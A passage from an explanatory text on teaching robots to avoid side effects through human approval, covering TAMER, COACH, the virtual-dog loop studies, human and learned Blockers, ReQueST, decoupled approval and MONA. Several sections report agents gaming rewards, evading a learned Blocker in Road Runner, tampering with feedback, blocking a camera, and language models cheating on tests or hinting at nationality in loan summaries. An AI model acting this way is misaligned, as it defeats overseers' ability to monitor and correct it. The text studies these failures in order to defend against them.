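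This calculation has no target value, which is the main difference from TAMER. If TAMER predicts an approval of 5 for an action and the trainer sends 1, TAMER lowers its prediction. COACH makes an action more likely after any praise, however faint, and changes nothing when there is no signal. A trainer can therefore gradually reduce the praise and eventually leave, and the robot will keep its current behaviour.

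If the signals equal the advantage, COACH improves the agent's expected reward until the policy reaches a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. To supply exact advantages, the trainer would need to know the agent's policy exactly, but in practice the trainer can only estimate it by watching the agent.

### From a wheeled robot to Minecraft

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose whether to drive forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or stay still. The trainer sent +1, +4 or −1 from a Nintendo Wii controller. The robot learned five behaviours around a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, each in under two minutes, using image features the researchers had built by hand for those two objects.

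Three of the behaviours were simple, such as following the ball. The other two built on earlier lessons. To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, for instance, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it there, and sent a +4 at the end.

TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the other two, and it kept forgetting. To show why, MacGlashan and colleagues taught the robot to stay put when it saw the ball, using a rapid burst of praise, and to drive forwards when it saw only the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed. The trainer then praised it once for staying, and it drove off. The burst had made TAMER's predicted value for staying high, and TAMER treated the single piece of praise as evidence of a much lower value, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for driving. A robot could go wrong in the same way if it gets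 warm praise for its first detour round the rug and only a nod for its twentieth.

The trainer in this study was a co-author who deliberately used fading praise and lures, so the comparison favours the algorithm designed for them. The comparison is also qualitative, with no count of trials. The penalty method of Saisubramanian and colleagues is immune to the problem with fading praise because it gives every "good" the same value, but it remains vulnerable when a "good" turns into a "bad".

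The TurtleBot's policy was a simple function of those hand-built features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced that function with a neural network that learns from raw images, and called the result Deep COACH. Like Deep TAMER, it starts with an image compressor trained in advance and then frozen. They tested it in a square room in Minecraft. In one task the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle, and in the other it had to patrol the edge clockwise.

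Two of the authors acted as trainers. With fewer than a hundred feedback signals, and 10 to 15 minutes per task, they taught the Deep COACH agent both to reach the block and to patrol the room. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed a substantial number of signals before its behaviour visibly changed. On the patrol task it stopped often, and in some trials it forgot the task permanently. Deep COACH sometimes cut across the middle of the room late in training, but it nearly always recovered. The original COACH, running on the same compressed images, failed at both tasks.

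The trainers sent mostly negative signals at the start and fewer signals overall as the agent improved. Arumugam and colleagues read the decline as evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy, although tired trainers would also send fewer signals. The early negative feedback is harder to explain if the trainers were signalling the advantage. The advantage averages zero over the agent's own choices, because the formula subtracts their average value, *V*, so a trainer who signalled it exactly would give even a beginner as much praise as blame. These trainers seem to have compared the agent with the behaviour they wanted, which is how Arumugam and colleagues describe the feedback at one point.

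Deep COACH also stores old signals and learns from them repeatedly, which fits poorly with the theory that each signal is about the agent's policy at the time. To compensate, it multiplies each stored example by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the agent pushed boxes over the doormat 40 per cent of the time when the trainer praised it, and does so 2 per cent of the time now, the old praise gets a twentieth of its original weight. The correction only accounts for how often the agent takes the action, so the signal still counts as praise even if the trainer would disapprove today.

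### When the trainer means something else

A trainer may not signal advantages. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) therefore worked out what COACH does under three kinds of feedback. The trainer might give only the immediate reward of the last step, the advantage, or what they call policy feedback, which is 1 if the action is the one the trainer would have chosen and 0 otherwise.

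The original COACH can settle on a poor policy under both immediate rewards and policy feedback, because it ignores the discount factor *γ*. In one example, going left brings about 4 points now and 10 on the next step, while going right brings 10 now. Left is worth 4 + 10*γ*, which beats 10 only if *γ* is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if *γ* were 1, so it goes left even when the trainer wants quick results.

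Their variant, E-COACH (the E is for "episodic"), multiplies each signal by *γ* once for every step since the start of the episode. It also credits every action with all the feedback that follows it. This is right for immediate rewards, because the rewards that follow an action are what the action is worth. It also works for advantages, even though each advantage already takes the future into account. The proof relies on the same fact that ruled out the formula as a description of the Minecraft trainers, which is that the advantages of later actions average zero. They therefore cancel out and leave only the advantage of the action itself. Under policy feedback, an agent that is always right collects 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, and any wrong action removes a term, so the policy the trainer has in mind earns the highest total.

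Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges in all three cases, to a local optimum or to a saddle point (where the slope is zero but some nearby policies are better). In a simulated 10-by-10 grid world, it did well under all three, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had some difficulty with advantages. A formula generated all of this feedback consistently. The proofs don't cover a trainer who switches between signalling the advantage and pointing out right and wrong, and the dog experiment suggests that people may well mix the two.

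### Collecting praise in the garden

The argument for policy feedback also assumes that a faultless agent collects a point at every step forever, but household jobs end. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect one last point, or it can step back for 0 points and forward for 1, and repeat this forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, moving back and forth earns a total of about 9.7 points, compared with 1 for finishing.

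Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, found that people readily give feedback with this flaw. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. On a grid of nine squares, the path ran up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right corner, and the other four squares were garden. Each person watched 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible move, and rated each step on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to +1 (a few treats).

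A dog that starts in the bottom left corner and goes up, up, right, down, down, left takes three correct steps along the path, two into and through the garden, and one back out to where it began. Trainers praised the steps along the path and the step out of the garden, and punished the two in between. The whole loop earned an average of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 trainers gave it a positive total. A dog that maximised its rewards would repeat the loop and never enter the house. Feedback meant to protect the garden would therefore lead the dog to trample the flowerbeds on every lap. In the same way, a robot that maximises total praise, and gets some each time it moves its box off the rug, can earn more by pushing the box back on so that it can move it off again.

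When Ho and colleagues asked the trainers, most thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. So most of them probably weren't assuming that a dog minds scolding so much more than it enjoys praise that the loop would leave it worse off.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported the experiment again, with further analysis and new studies. The researchers computed the best policy for a reward-maximising dog under each trainer's ratings, with a discount factor of 0.99. For 38 of the 39 trainers, the dog ended up walking in circles. To check whether the slider's mixture of shocks and words had confused people, they had a new group of 80 use either purely physical or purely verbal rewards and punishments. In each half, about nine in ten still gave feedback that produced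 a net positive reward for repeating a loop.

The trainers had two main styles. Fifteen praised steps towards the house and punished all others. Sixteen judged the ground the dog stepped on, so they praised a dog for walking along the path even when it was heading away from the house. The second style gives better data for a penalty function, because walking the wrong way along a path does no harm and shouldn't be penalised. It doesn't work as a reward, though, because a dog can keep earning praise by pacing up and down the path.

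The feedback changes when people train a single dog that improves over several days. Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a dog for eight game days, and the script made it walk the loop on the last day. Trainers now gave the loop +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, and the average fell to 0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Praise for correct steps along the path had faded by then but was still about 0.43. That is between the advantage of those steps, which would have been close to zero after a week without a mistake, and a fixed label, which would not have faded at all.

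These studies also give evidence on whether trainers can estimate the agent's policy, as COACH requires. After each day, the trainers rated the dog's ability, and in the eight-day study their ratings correlated at 0.95 with how reliably the script made the dog choose the right step. They were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before. The 2019 article reports a correlation of 0.44 for those judgments, while the 2015 paper reported 0.85 for what appears to be the same group.

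Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate rather than to reinforce behaviour. For example, a trainer gives a dog a treat to tell it that the step it took was right, and expects it to understand. *Punishment*, a later paper on the same question, supports this conclusion. It reports that people expected a punishment that conveyed the message without any loss to the offender to work as well as one that imposed a loss.

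This is strong evidence against feeding raw approval to an agent that adds it up, but it supports COACH less than it appears to. In the model that Ho and colleagues prefer, a signal is closer to a fixed label than to an advantage, because it indicates whether an action matches the behaviour the trainer wants, and that doesn't change as the dog improves.

Designers can also avoid the loops by basing the extra reward on a potential, a number attached to each state. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it is the discounted difference in a fixed potential between one state and the next. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that returns to its starting state gains nothing overall, because it loses as many points when the potential falls as it earns when the potential rises. But the classical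 guarantee assumes that the potential never changes, and a trainer whose standards rise is changing it.

### What defenders of fixed labels can answer

Shah and colleagues report Knox and Stone's reply that TAMER can follow feedback that drifts because it keeps updating its model. TAMER also needs only the ranking of the actions in a state, which stays the same because the advantage subtracts the same *V* from every action. In the table above, the order is floor, doormat, rug in both columns.

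That holds if every prediction is up to date, but predictions for actions the robot has given up are not. Suppose the robot learned to predict +5 for the doormat early on and +10 for the floor. As it settles into choosing the floor, the trainer praises it less and the prediction for the floor falls towards zero. Once that prediction drops below 5, the robot goes back to the doormat, receives −5, and soon returns to the floor. In Tetris such a relapse means a few bad moves, but here the robot dirties the doormat, possibly more than once.

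A better solution is to change how trainers are asked for feedback. Trainers in the dog experiment had just watched the dog twice and been told how good it was, which encouraged them to compare its actions with its earlier behaviour. If a robot asks about single actions in random order, as in the approval condition of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the trainer has little recent behaviour to compare them with. The first garden experiment came close to this by using a new dog for every step, and the largest group of trainers there judged each step by the ground the dog walked on. An instruction such as "press 'bad' whenever something gets dirty, however well the robot is doing" might make the standard more stable, but none of these experiments tried one.

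### A policy with no price list

COACH copes with shifting standards by storing no explicit penalties, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to reduce side effects. After training, the robot avoids the rug, but it contains no entry such as "pushing over wool: 10" that an owner could read and correct. An owner who is happy for the robot to cross the old doormat in an emergency has no number to change. The method also has no penalty to weigh against the task, so it cannot apply a slack of three moves or weigh 12 moves against 30.

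The robot also can't transfer what it learns to another task. A COACH policy specifies which way to steer when pushing this box in this room, so the trainer has to start again when the robot mops, whereas a penalty for dirtying wool applies equally to pushing boxes, mopping and moving chairs. Deep COACH can reuse its image compressor for a new task in the same surroundings, but the trainer still has to give new feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues think COACH could easily be extended to combine human feedback with a programmed task reward, which would at least spare the trainer from teaching the robot its task, but they did not test this.

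It should be possible to derive penalties from comparative feedback by recording what the robot was doing when it received each rating. In the table, the doormat scores +5 when the robot always crosses the rug, so it must be 5 better than the rug. It scores −5 when the robot always keeps to the floor, so it must be 5 worse than the floor. If the floor has a penalty of 0, the doormat's is 5 and the rug's is 10, and the two ratings that seemed contradictory fit a single set of penalties. None of the three COACH papers attempts this. It would need trainers whose ratings match the formula, which the ratings of the alright dog give little reason to expect. If the trainer sends only "good" and "bad", the same reasoning puts the doormat between the floor and the rug but doesn't show how far apart the penalties are.

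## Whether harm must happen before it can be disapproved

TAMER and COACH interpret disapproval differently, but under both methods the trainer gives it after the robot has acted. This delay hardly matters in Tetris, because the next game starts with an empty board. But if the robot stains a rug by pushing a box across it, the rug is still stained on the next run.

Knox and Stone's TAMER agent stops choosing an action only after disapproval has lowered that action's predicted approval below another's. If nothing has taught the agent about rugs, it has to dirty one before it can learn that people disapprove. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues make the same point in *Trial without Error* (2017) about any agent that learns by trial and error without a model of its surroundings. Such an agent won't avoid a harmful action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received a penalty.

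### Counting the stains

Suppose the trainer notices and disapproves of each harmful action with probability *q*, independently of the others. The first disapproval comes at the *n*th harmful action with probability (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1) · *q*, so the expected number of harmful actions up to and including that one is

*1 · q + 2 · (1 − q)q + 3 · (1 − q)²q + … = 1/q*

If a trainer catches half of all pushes over the rug (*q* = 0.5), the robot makes two such pushes, on average, before the first "bad".

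The expected number of stains depends on how widely the robot generalizes from each "bad". If the rug covers 40 squares of floor and the robot learns about each square separately, it needs a first disapproval for every square, and the expected number is 40 × 2 = 80. If the robot has a single feature for "rug", the first "bad" applies to all 40 squares and the expected number is 2.

These figures are lower bounds, because one disapproval may not be enough. Suppose the trainer has praised the route over the rug for its speed, so a TAMER agent predicts an approval of 0.5 for the rug and 0 for bare floor. If the agent corrects a fifth of its error each time, a signal of −1 lowers the rug's prediction by 0.3, to 0.2, which is still above the prediction for bare floor. A second −1 lowers it by 0.24, to −0.04, and the robot then changes its route. Two disapprovals take 2/*q* harmful actions on average,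 or four stains for the same half-attentive trainer.

Some agents never completely stop taking forbidden actions, even when they are penalized for them. Saunders and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with large penalties for forbidden actions but nothing to prevent those actions. In Pong, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could gain by playing well, yet the agent still occasionally made the forbidden move. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that keeps learning overwrites what it had learned about situations it now rarely meets. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to the forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its top-rated action.

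Even a trainer who never misses a harmful action (*q* = 1) has to see one before disapproving of it, and when the effect is severe and irreversible, such as a broken heirloom, one is too many. A robot that learns from executed actions can avoid that first harm only by learning from less serious ones. For example, disapproval for knocking over a plastic beaker could teach it not to knock over a porcelain vase, as long as its features put the two in the same category.

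### The case for judging first

People can disapprove of a harm before it happens. A driving instructor grabs the wheel before the car reaches the cyclist, and chemists avoid certain substances that, as Saunders and colleagues point out, no human has ever been exposed to. If trainers look ahead, as Knox and Stone believe, a trainer who can foresee the stain when pressing "bad" could often have foreseen it a second earlier, while the box was still on bare floor.

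If a person stops each proposed harmful action with probability *b*, the expected number that get through before the first stop is (1 − *b*)/*b*, or 1/*b* − 1. This is one fewer than if the person disapproved after the fact with the same probability, because the robot never carries out the action that the person stops. With *b* = 0.5, the robot stains the rug once on average instead of twice, or 40 times instead of 80 if it learns about every square separately. With *b* = 1, it never stains the rug.

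People probably notice more damage than they foresee, so it is fairer to compare a good observer with a mediocre forecaster. A perfect observer allows one stain. A forecaster who stops a fraction *b* of harmful proposals allows 1/*b* − 1 stains on average, which is fewer than one if *b* is more than half. If the observer notices only half the stains, the forecaster breaks even by stopping a third of the harmful proposals.

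This favours judging first, but the calculation assumes that failures of foresight are independent. A trainer who doesn't know that the box leaks will approve every crossing, so *b* is zero for them however carefully they watch. But they would notice the first stain immediately. Unlike inattention, ignorance leads to the same mistake every time, which is the best argument for letting the trainer see results.

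### A hand on the controls

Saunders and colleagues have a person look at the current state and the agent's proposed action at each step, before the agent acts. They define a catastrophic action as one that is unacceptable under any circumstances, even early in training. If the proposed action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward. The person would stop a box-pushing robot at the edge of the rug, and the robot would still learn that crossing it is bad.

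No one can watch an agent for the tens of millions of steps that this kind of learning often takes. The researchers therefore recorded every proposed action along with the person's decision, and they trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. The Blocker then permanently replaced the person. The researchers set its threshold to reduce the risk of allowing a catastrophic action, even if that meant blocking some harmless ones.

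Two of the researchers oversaw the first four and a half hours of training. Deaths in Atari games harm nobody, so the researchers chose certain actions to count as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With a person and then the Blocker overseeing them, they caused none and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents to enter the forbidden zone, including an agent that had previously earned points for entering it.

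The third game, Road Runner, was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying that level than by going on to the next. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found another way, which was to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight.

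A household robot has a similar incentive, because crossing the rug saves it 18 moves. If its Blocker recognised the rug only in daylight, a robot that kept experimenting could learn to make its deliveries after dark. The same problem arises with any learned judge when the agent benefits from evading it.

The human labour is the other cost. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

*C = t × ρ × N*

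Here *t* is the time a person needs per observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, giving about 4.4 hours. But once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. At that rate from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. So the safer an agent already is, the longer a person must watch it to train a Blocker. A robot that headed for the rug once a day would need four months to supply 120 examples, unless somebody led it there on purpose.

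The agents could also avoid all of these catastrophes at the last moment, a property that Saunders and colleagues call local avoidability. The stain on the rug is locally avoidable because the robot can stop at the edge. If a heavy box is already sliding down a ramp towards the rug, it is too late to prevent the damage, so the overseer has to intervene at the top of the ramp. A Blocker also forbids an action outright, which is appropriate for the heirloom. But a robot that may never cross a rug cannot make deliveries in a room where the rug runs from wall to wall.

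Later work with physical robots keeps the intervening person but changes what the robot learns from the intervention. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF treats a person taking over as a negative reward, so the person has to know when to step in but needn't be very good at the task. Another method, HIL-SERL, also stores the person's corrective movements for the robot to learn from. Both still need somebody to watch the robot and decide when to act. *UniIntervene++* gives that job to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control. A person can still take over as a fallback. These systems are for teaching physical tasks, and operators intervene when a robot is making no progress as well as when it is about to break something, so an intervention is a less specific signal about side effects than the blocks in Pong.

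### Imagined stains

A person supervising a robot at its controls has to wait for it to propose something harmful. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this wait with a method called ReQueST, which has a user judge simulated behaviour. ReQueST first uses recorded behaviour to train a simulator that predicts how the environment responds to actions. It then generates imagined sequences of events, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A model learns to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The agent acts in the real environment only after this, using the simulator and the predicted labels to plan.

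The method looks for sequences that will teach it something. Some are sequences on which several copies of the label model disagree. Others are ones that the model rates very highly, since these expose mistakes that an agent would otherwise exploit, or very poorly, or ones unlike anything the user has judged so far. The search maximises

*J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)*

where *J* measures how useful it would be to ask about the sequence *τ*, *p* is how likely the simulator considers that sequence, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. With a low *λ*, the user may have to judge impossible events. With a high one, the questions stay close to what usually happens.

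In one test, an agent had to cross a square to a goal without entering a trap. It trained from the lower left corner, far from the trap, and after training it started from the upper right, next to the trap. Two comparison agents got feedback only on steps they had taken. They almost never came near the trap in training, so they learned nothing about it, and afterwards they failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST used feedback on imagined positions inside the trap. Its model classified every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered one.

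Reddy and colleagues designed this course to bring out the difference, and a program supplied all the labels. The comparison agents' failure is still informative. They seemed to succeed in training because they did no damage, but they learned nothing about the trap. A trainer who judges only executed actions has the same problem with a robot that spends its first month in a room without rugs.

ReQueST's weak point is the data for its simulator. Reddy and colleagues collected theirs by letting agents act at random, and they concede that random behaviour may lead agents into unsafe states. They argue that one simulator can serve many later tasks, so any damage the agent does while exploring is spread across those tasks.

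*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random exploration and the simulated user with people. The task was to collect up to three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering an agent around the arena, under instructions to explore thoroughly and avoid danger. The data from these 160 person-hours trained the simulator. Contractors then spent only ten more person-hours, over two rounds, judging short clips that the simulator generated. For each clip, they drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how good or bad every moment was.

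The resulting agent caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard trial-and-error learner, which fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The tradeoff was that the agent ate two apples on average, while the standard learner ate all three.

Simple labels did much worse than curves. When contractors used only "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", the agent barely managed to eat one apple, mainly because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. This result is less discouraging for side effects, because the agent had to learn the task as well as the danger from those labels, whereas a robot with a learned penalty function already has a reward for its task.

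### What the simulator has to contain

When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall in it, retrained the simulator and collected new judgements, the final agent was about as safe as before. The contractors could still recognise an edge, and had instructions to draw a negative curve whenever the agent came close to one.

The same could work for the rug. If an imagined clip shows a leaking box on a pale rug, the trainer can disapprove even if the simulator has no data about stains and leaves the rug spotless. So the simulator needs to show the cause clearly enough for a trainer who understands the effect to predict it. If the trainer doesn't understand the effect, a clip of a clean rug will confirm the mistake, and the trainer will label the action "good" even though it ruins the rug in reality.

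A curve that is negative while the robot approaches danger causes the same problem for a penalty function as a far-sighted trainer's "bad", because the robot is penalized for being on harmless floor beside the rug. Some dangers also have no visible warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the gripper opens. They suggest that a simulator might learn about this danger from dropped plastic cups, but they did not test the idea.

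Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend a simpler kind of simulation when exploring the real world would be risky. Their robot tries actions in a simulator that returns a penalty for each side effect. In their experiments it chose a random action 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, and at all three rates it learned enough to reduce its side effects considerably. But somebody has to put the penalties into the simulator beforehand. A designer who knew to give the rug a penalty of 10 could have written that into the robot's model instead, and the original problem was that the designer did not know. Simulation with a human judge avoids this circularity but requires many hours of safe recordings.

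### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action an agent takes from the action it asks about. At every step, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out the first. The supervisor judges only the second, and the agent learns only from that judgement.

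Decoupled approval is meant to prevent tampering, in which an agent interferes with the feedback itself. Suppose a robot can wedge down the trainer's "good" button. Under ordinary approval, praise immediately follows the wedging, so the robot learns to repeat it. Under decoupled approval, the false praise goes to whatever action the robot happened to ask about, which on average gives no action an advantage over the others. The proof assumes that tampering raises the score of every action the robot could ask about by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, since some actions might raise only their own score.

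In a test of the method, an agent collected apples in a three-dimensional world and received its feedback through the distance between two blocks, which it could push. A standard learner tampered with the blocks in 78 per cent of episodes. An agent that learned from approval of its executed actions did so in 18 per cent, and a decoupled version of the same agent in 6 per cent. An agent whose feedback didn't depend on the blocks also moved them in 6 per cent, so the decoupled agent's tampering was probably accidental. A trained network supplied the approval, and the agents took roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could judge.

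Decoupling doesn't protect the rug, though, because the robot still carries out its first action whatever the supervisor thinks of the second. Suppose the robot crosses the rug with probability *p* at each step and asks about crossing with the same probability, and the supervisor objects with probability *q* when asked about crossing. The first objection takes 1/(*pq*) steps on average, so the robot crosses the rug an average of *p* × 1/(*pq*) = 1/*q* times by then, the same as with feedback on executed actions. In any one run, the objection may come before the first crossing or only after many.

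To do better, the robot has to ask about the rug more often than it crosses it. If it asks four times as often and *q* is 0.5, the expected number of crossings falls from two to one half. Saisubramanian and colleagues' approval condition is the extreme case, because the robot asks about randomly chosen actions before it starts work and so before it crosses the rug at all.

Uesato and colleagues also describe an arrangement that could prevent the damage completely. The agent describes its proposed action to the supervisor, waits for a score, and does nothing if the score is too low. They present this as an impractical ideal, since a person would have to answer before every step, whereas decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer later.

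Larger actions are easier to judge before they happen. Few people can tell whether a certain voltage in the left wheel's motor is a good idea, but almost anyone can judge "take the box to the window, straight across the rug". Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest asking about goal locations rather than motor commands. However, a supervisor asked only about "take the box to the window" may forget that there is a rug in the way.

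### Approval that ignores the results

The supervisor's blindness to outcomes looks like a handicap, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make it a requirement. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

*r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)*

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Like a TAMER agent, a MONA agent considers only its next action and relies on the overseer to judge longer-term effects. MONA also requires that the overseer's estimate not depend on the action's actual outcome.

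The rule guards against harmful plans made of innocent steps. For example, a robot might close the living-room door so that the trainer can't see in, then cut across the rug to collect its reward for a quick delivery. An agent that maximises its total reward learns to close the door because of the reward that follows, whereas a MONA agent learns to close it only if the overseer thinks doing so is a good idea.

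One of the three experiments closely resembles this. An agent in a small grid world had to push one of two boxes into a hole for one point, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box in the hole. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for two points. The MONA agent pushed in one box. In the other two experiments, one language model wrote software tests and then a program to pass them, and another prepared loan applications and then ruled on them. Both models learned to cheat under ordinary training but not under MONA. Programs and language models provided all the feedback.

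The loan experiment also shows why Farquhar and colleagues want to keep outcomes out of the approval. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In one version, the researchers scored each rewrite by whether a fixed copy of the decision-maker reached the right decision from it. The model learned to cheat again by hinting at nationality through the tone of its summary.

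Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues that draws the opposite conclusion about outcomes. It would show overseers a simulated outcome of an AI system's action before they judge it, as a remedy for systems that tell people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues are guarding against agents that manipulate outcomes, while Liang and colleagues are guarding against overseers' failure to predict them. The second problem seems far more common with household robots. If an overseer believes that boxes don't stain rugs, a strict ban on considering outcomes would keep the overseer from learning otherwise, even after the robot had ruined many rugs.

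MONA would not have saved the first rug, because it restricts what the approval may depend on but does not require the robot to wait for approval before acting. It also does not protect against a single harmful action that the overseer approves, such as crossing the rug. The method relies on the overseer having good foresight. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate in the grid world, the agent had to plan further ahead to do its task well, and the further ahead it planned, the more likely it was to block the camera. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and intended it for much more capable ones.

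### When a stain is a fair price

Judging harm before it happens requires hours of supervision (170 for Rahtz and colleagues' contractors), a simulator or a person's effort to imagine consequences, all before the robot does any useful work. That is hard to justify for a washable doormat. If cleaning a stain takes five minutes and the trainer notices half the stains, a robot with a suitable feature gets its first "bad" after two stains on average, or ten minutes of cleaning.

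Feedback after the fact is therefore reasonable for effects that are mild, repeated and reversible. If the effect is mild, each lesson does little harm. If it would be repeated, the lesson prevents more harm than it causes, as when a robot stains the doormat twice while learning not to cross it every day for years. If the owner can reverse it, the damage doesn't accumulate while the robot learns. The robot in Saisubramanian and colleagues' simulations could never clean up after itself, but a person with a brush could. The trainer also has to be able to see the damage, which rules out effects such as a scratch under the rug.

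Severe effects need to be judged before they happen, but a person doesn't have to watch every harmless step to do this. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the overseer could take a break while the agent stays in familiar situations. In one version, an algorithm blocks any action that seems likely to lead to an unfamiliar situation and sends it to a person, who can judge it later. A robot supervised this way would cross the doormat freely, but stop at its first wool rug and wait for an answer. The algorithm must catch every such action, however, and it would miss the wool rug if the robot had learned a single category for "soft floor covering".

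Someone has to decide in advance which effects are mild enough for the robot to learn about by accident. The robot can't decide this from past feedback if its trainer presses the same "bad" button for a dirty doormat as for a ruined rug.

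## What approval reveals about severity

A trainer who presses "bad" shows that an effect is worse than they will tolerate, but not how much worse. Suppose they disapprove whenever the true penalty, *R_N(s, a)*, exceeds a threshold *t*. With a threshold of 3, they press the same button whether the penalty is 5 for a doormat, 10 for a wool rug or 1,000 for an heirloom. "Good" likewise covers everything from no effect to a penalty of 3. The robot usually doesn't know the threshold either.

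The designer, not the trainer, therefore chooses the number *k* that the robot records for each "bad", and 10 is too high for the damage to the doormat. A smaller *k* wouldn't help the robot choose between two dirty routes, because it would shrink both totals by the same factor.

Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated strict and lenient approval, which differ only in the threshold. The threshold is zero for strict approval and somewhere between the doormat and the rug for lenient approval.

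### Three routes across the room

Suppose route A crosses two squares of wool rug and route B crosses three squares of doormat. Route C crosses neither, but takes longer. With *k* = 10, the totals are:

| Route | True penalty | Strict labels | Lenient labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two severe squares | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B: three mild squares | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| C: no side effects, but longer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

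If a sofa blocks route C, a robot with strict labels compares 20 with 30 and picks A, which does more damage. A robot with lenient labels compares 20 with 0 and correctly picks B.

If C is open and within the slack, a robot trained on strict labels takes C, the only clean route. Lenient labels give B and C the same total penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues' planner breaks ties in favour of the task, so it takes B, the shorter route, and dirties the doormat on every delivery.

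More generally, suppose that A has *a* severe squares, B has *b* mild ones, and a severe square is *r* times as bad as a mild one. Strict labels favour A whenever *a* < *b*, but A is really the worse route whenever *b* < *ra*. The robot therefore makes the wrong choice when

*a < b < ra*

With *r* = 2 and *a* = 2, this happens only when *b* is 3. But if the severe effect is a hundred times as bad as the mild one, the robot would break the heirloom once to avoid dirtying from 2 to 99 squares of doormat. Lenient labels cause the opposite mistake when *b* is greater than *ra*. With them, the robot would dirty 30 squares of doormat (a true penalty of 150) to avoid dirtying one square of rug (10).

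### Strict and lenient approval in simulation

A 2022 comparison by Saisubramanian and colleagues fits this pattern. When the robot could avoid all side effects, lenient approval did worse than strict approval because it gave no information about mild effects. The researchers tested an idealised trainer in the same rooms, who reported the exact penalty for every action. Strict approval reduced side effects considerably with as few answers as this trainer needed, so exact penalties were not essential when a route without side effects existed.

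The researchers then created box-pushing rooms where every path to the goal crossed some harmful floor. Strict approval performed worse there, which they attribute to its inability to tell mild side effects from severe ones. They had no such test for driving, because a car can always avoid splashing by slowing down.

The simulated trainer's threshold stayed fixed. Real trainers don't say whether they are strict or lenient, and the same person may be strict about the rug and lenient about the doormat. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that their framework could handle approval with more levels of severity, but they tested only strict and lenient approval.

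### Asking how bad it was

The obvious remedy is to ask a trainer who disapproves whether the effect was mild or severe. *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) calls this annotated approval and simulates it in two tasks. In one, a robot crosses a room with vases. Breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect, but on a hard floor it is severe. In the other, a robot pushes a box. Pushing it over wood is a mild side effect, and over carpet a severe one. The robot can prevent both by wrapping the box first, which takes one move.

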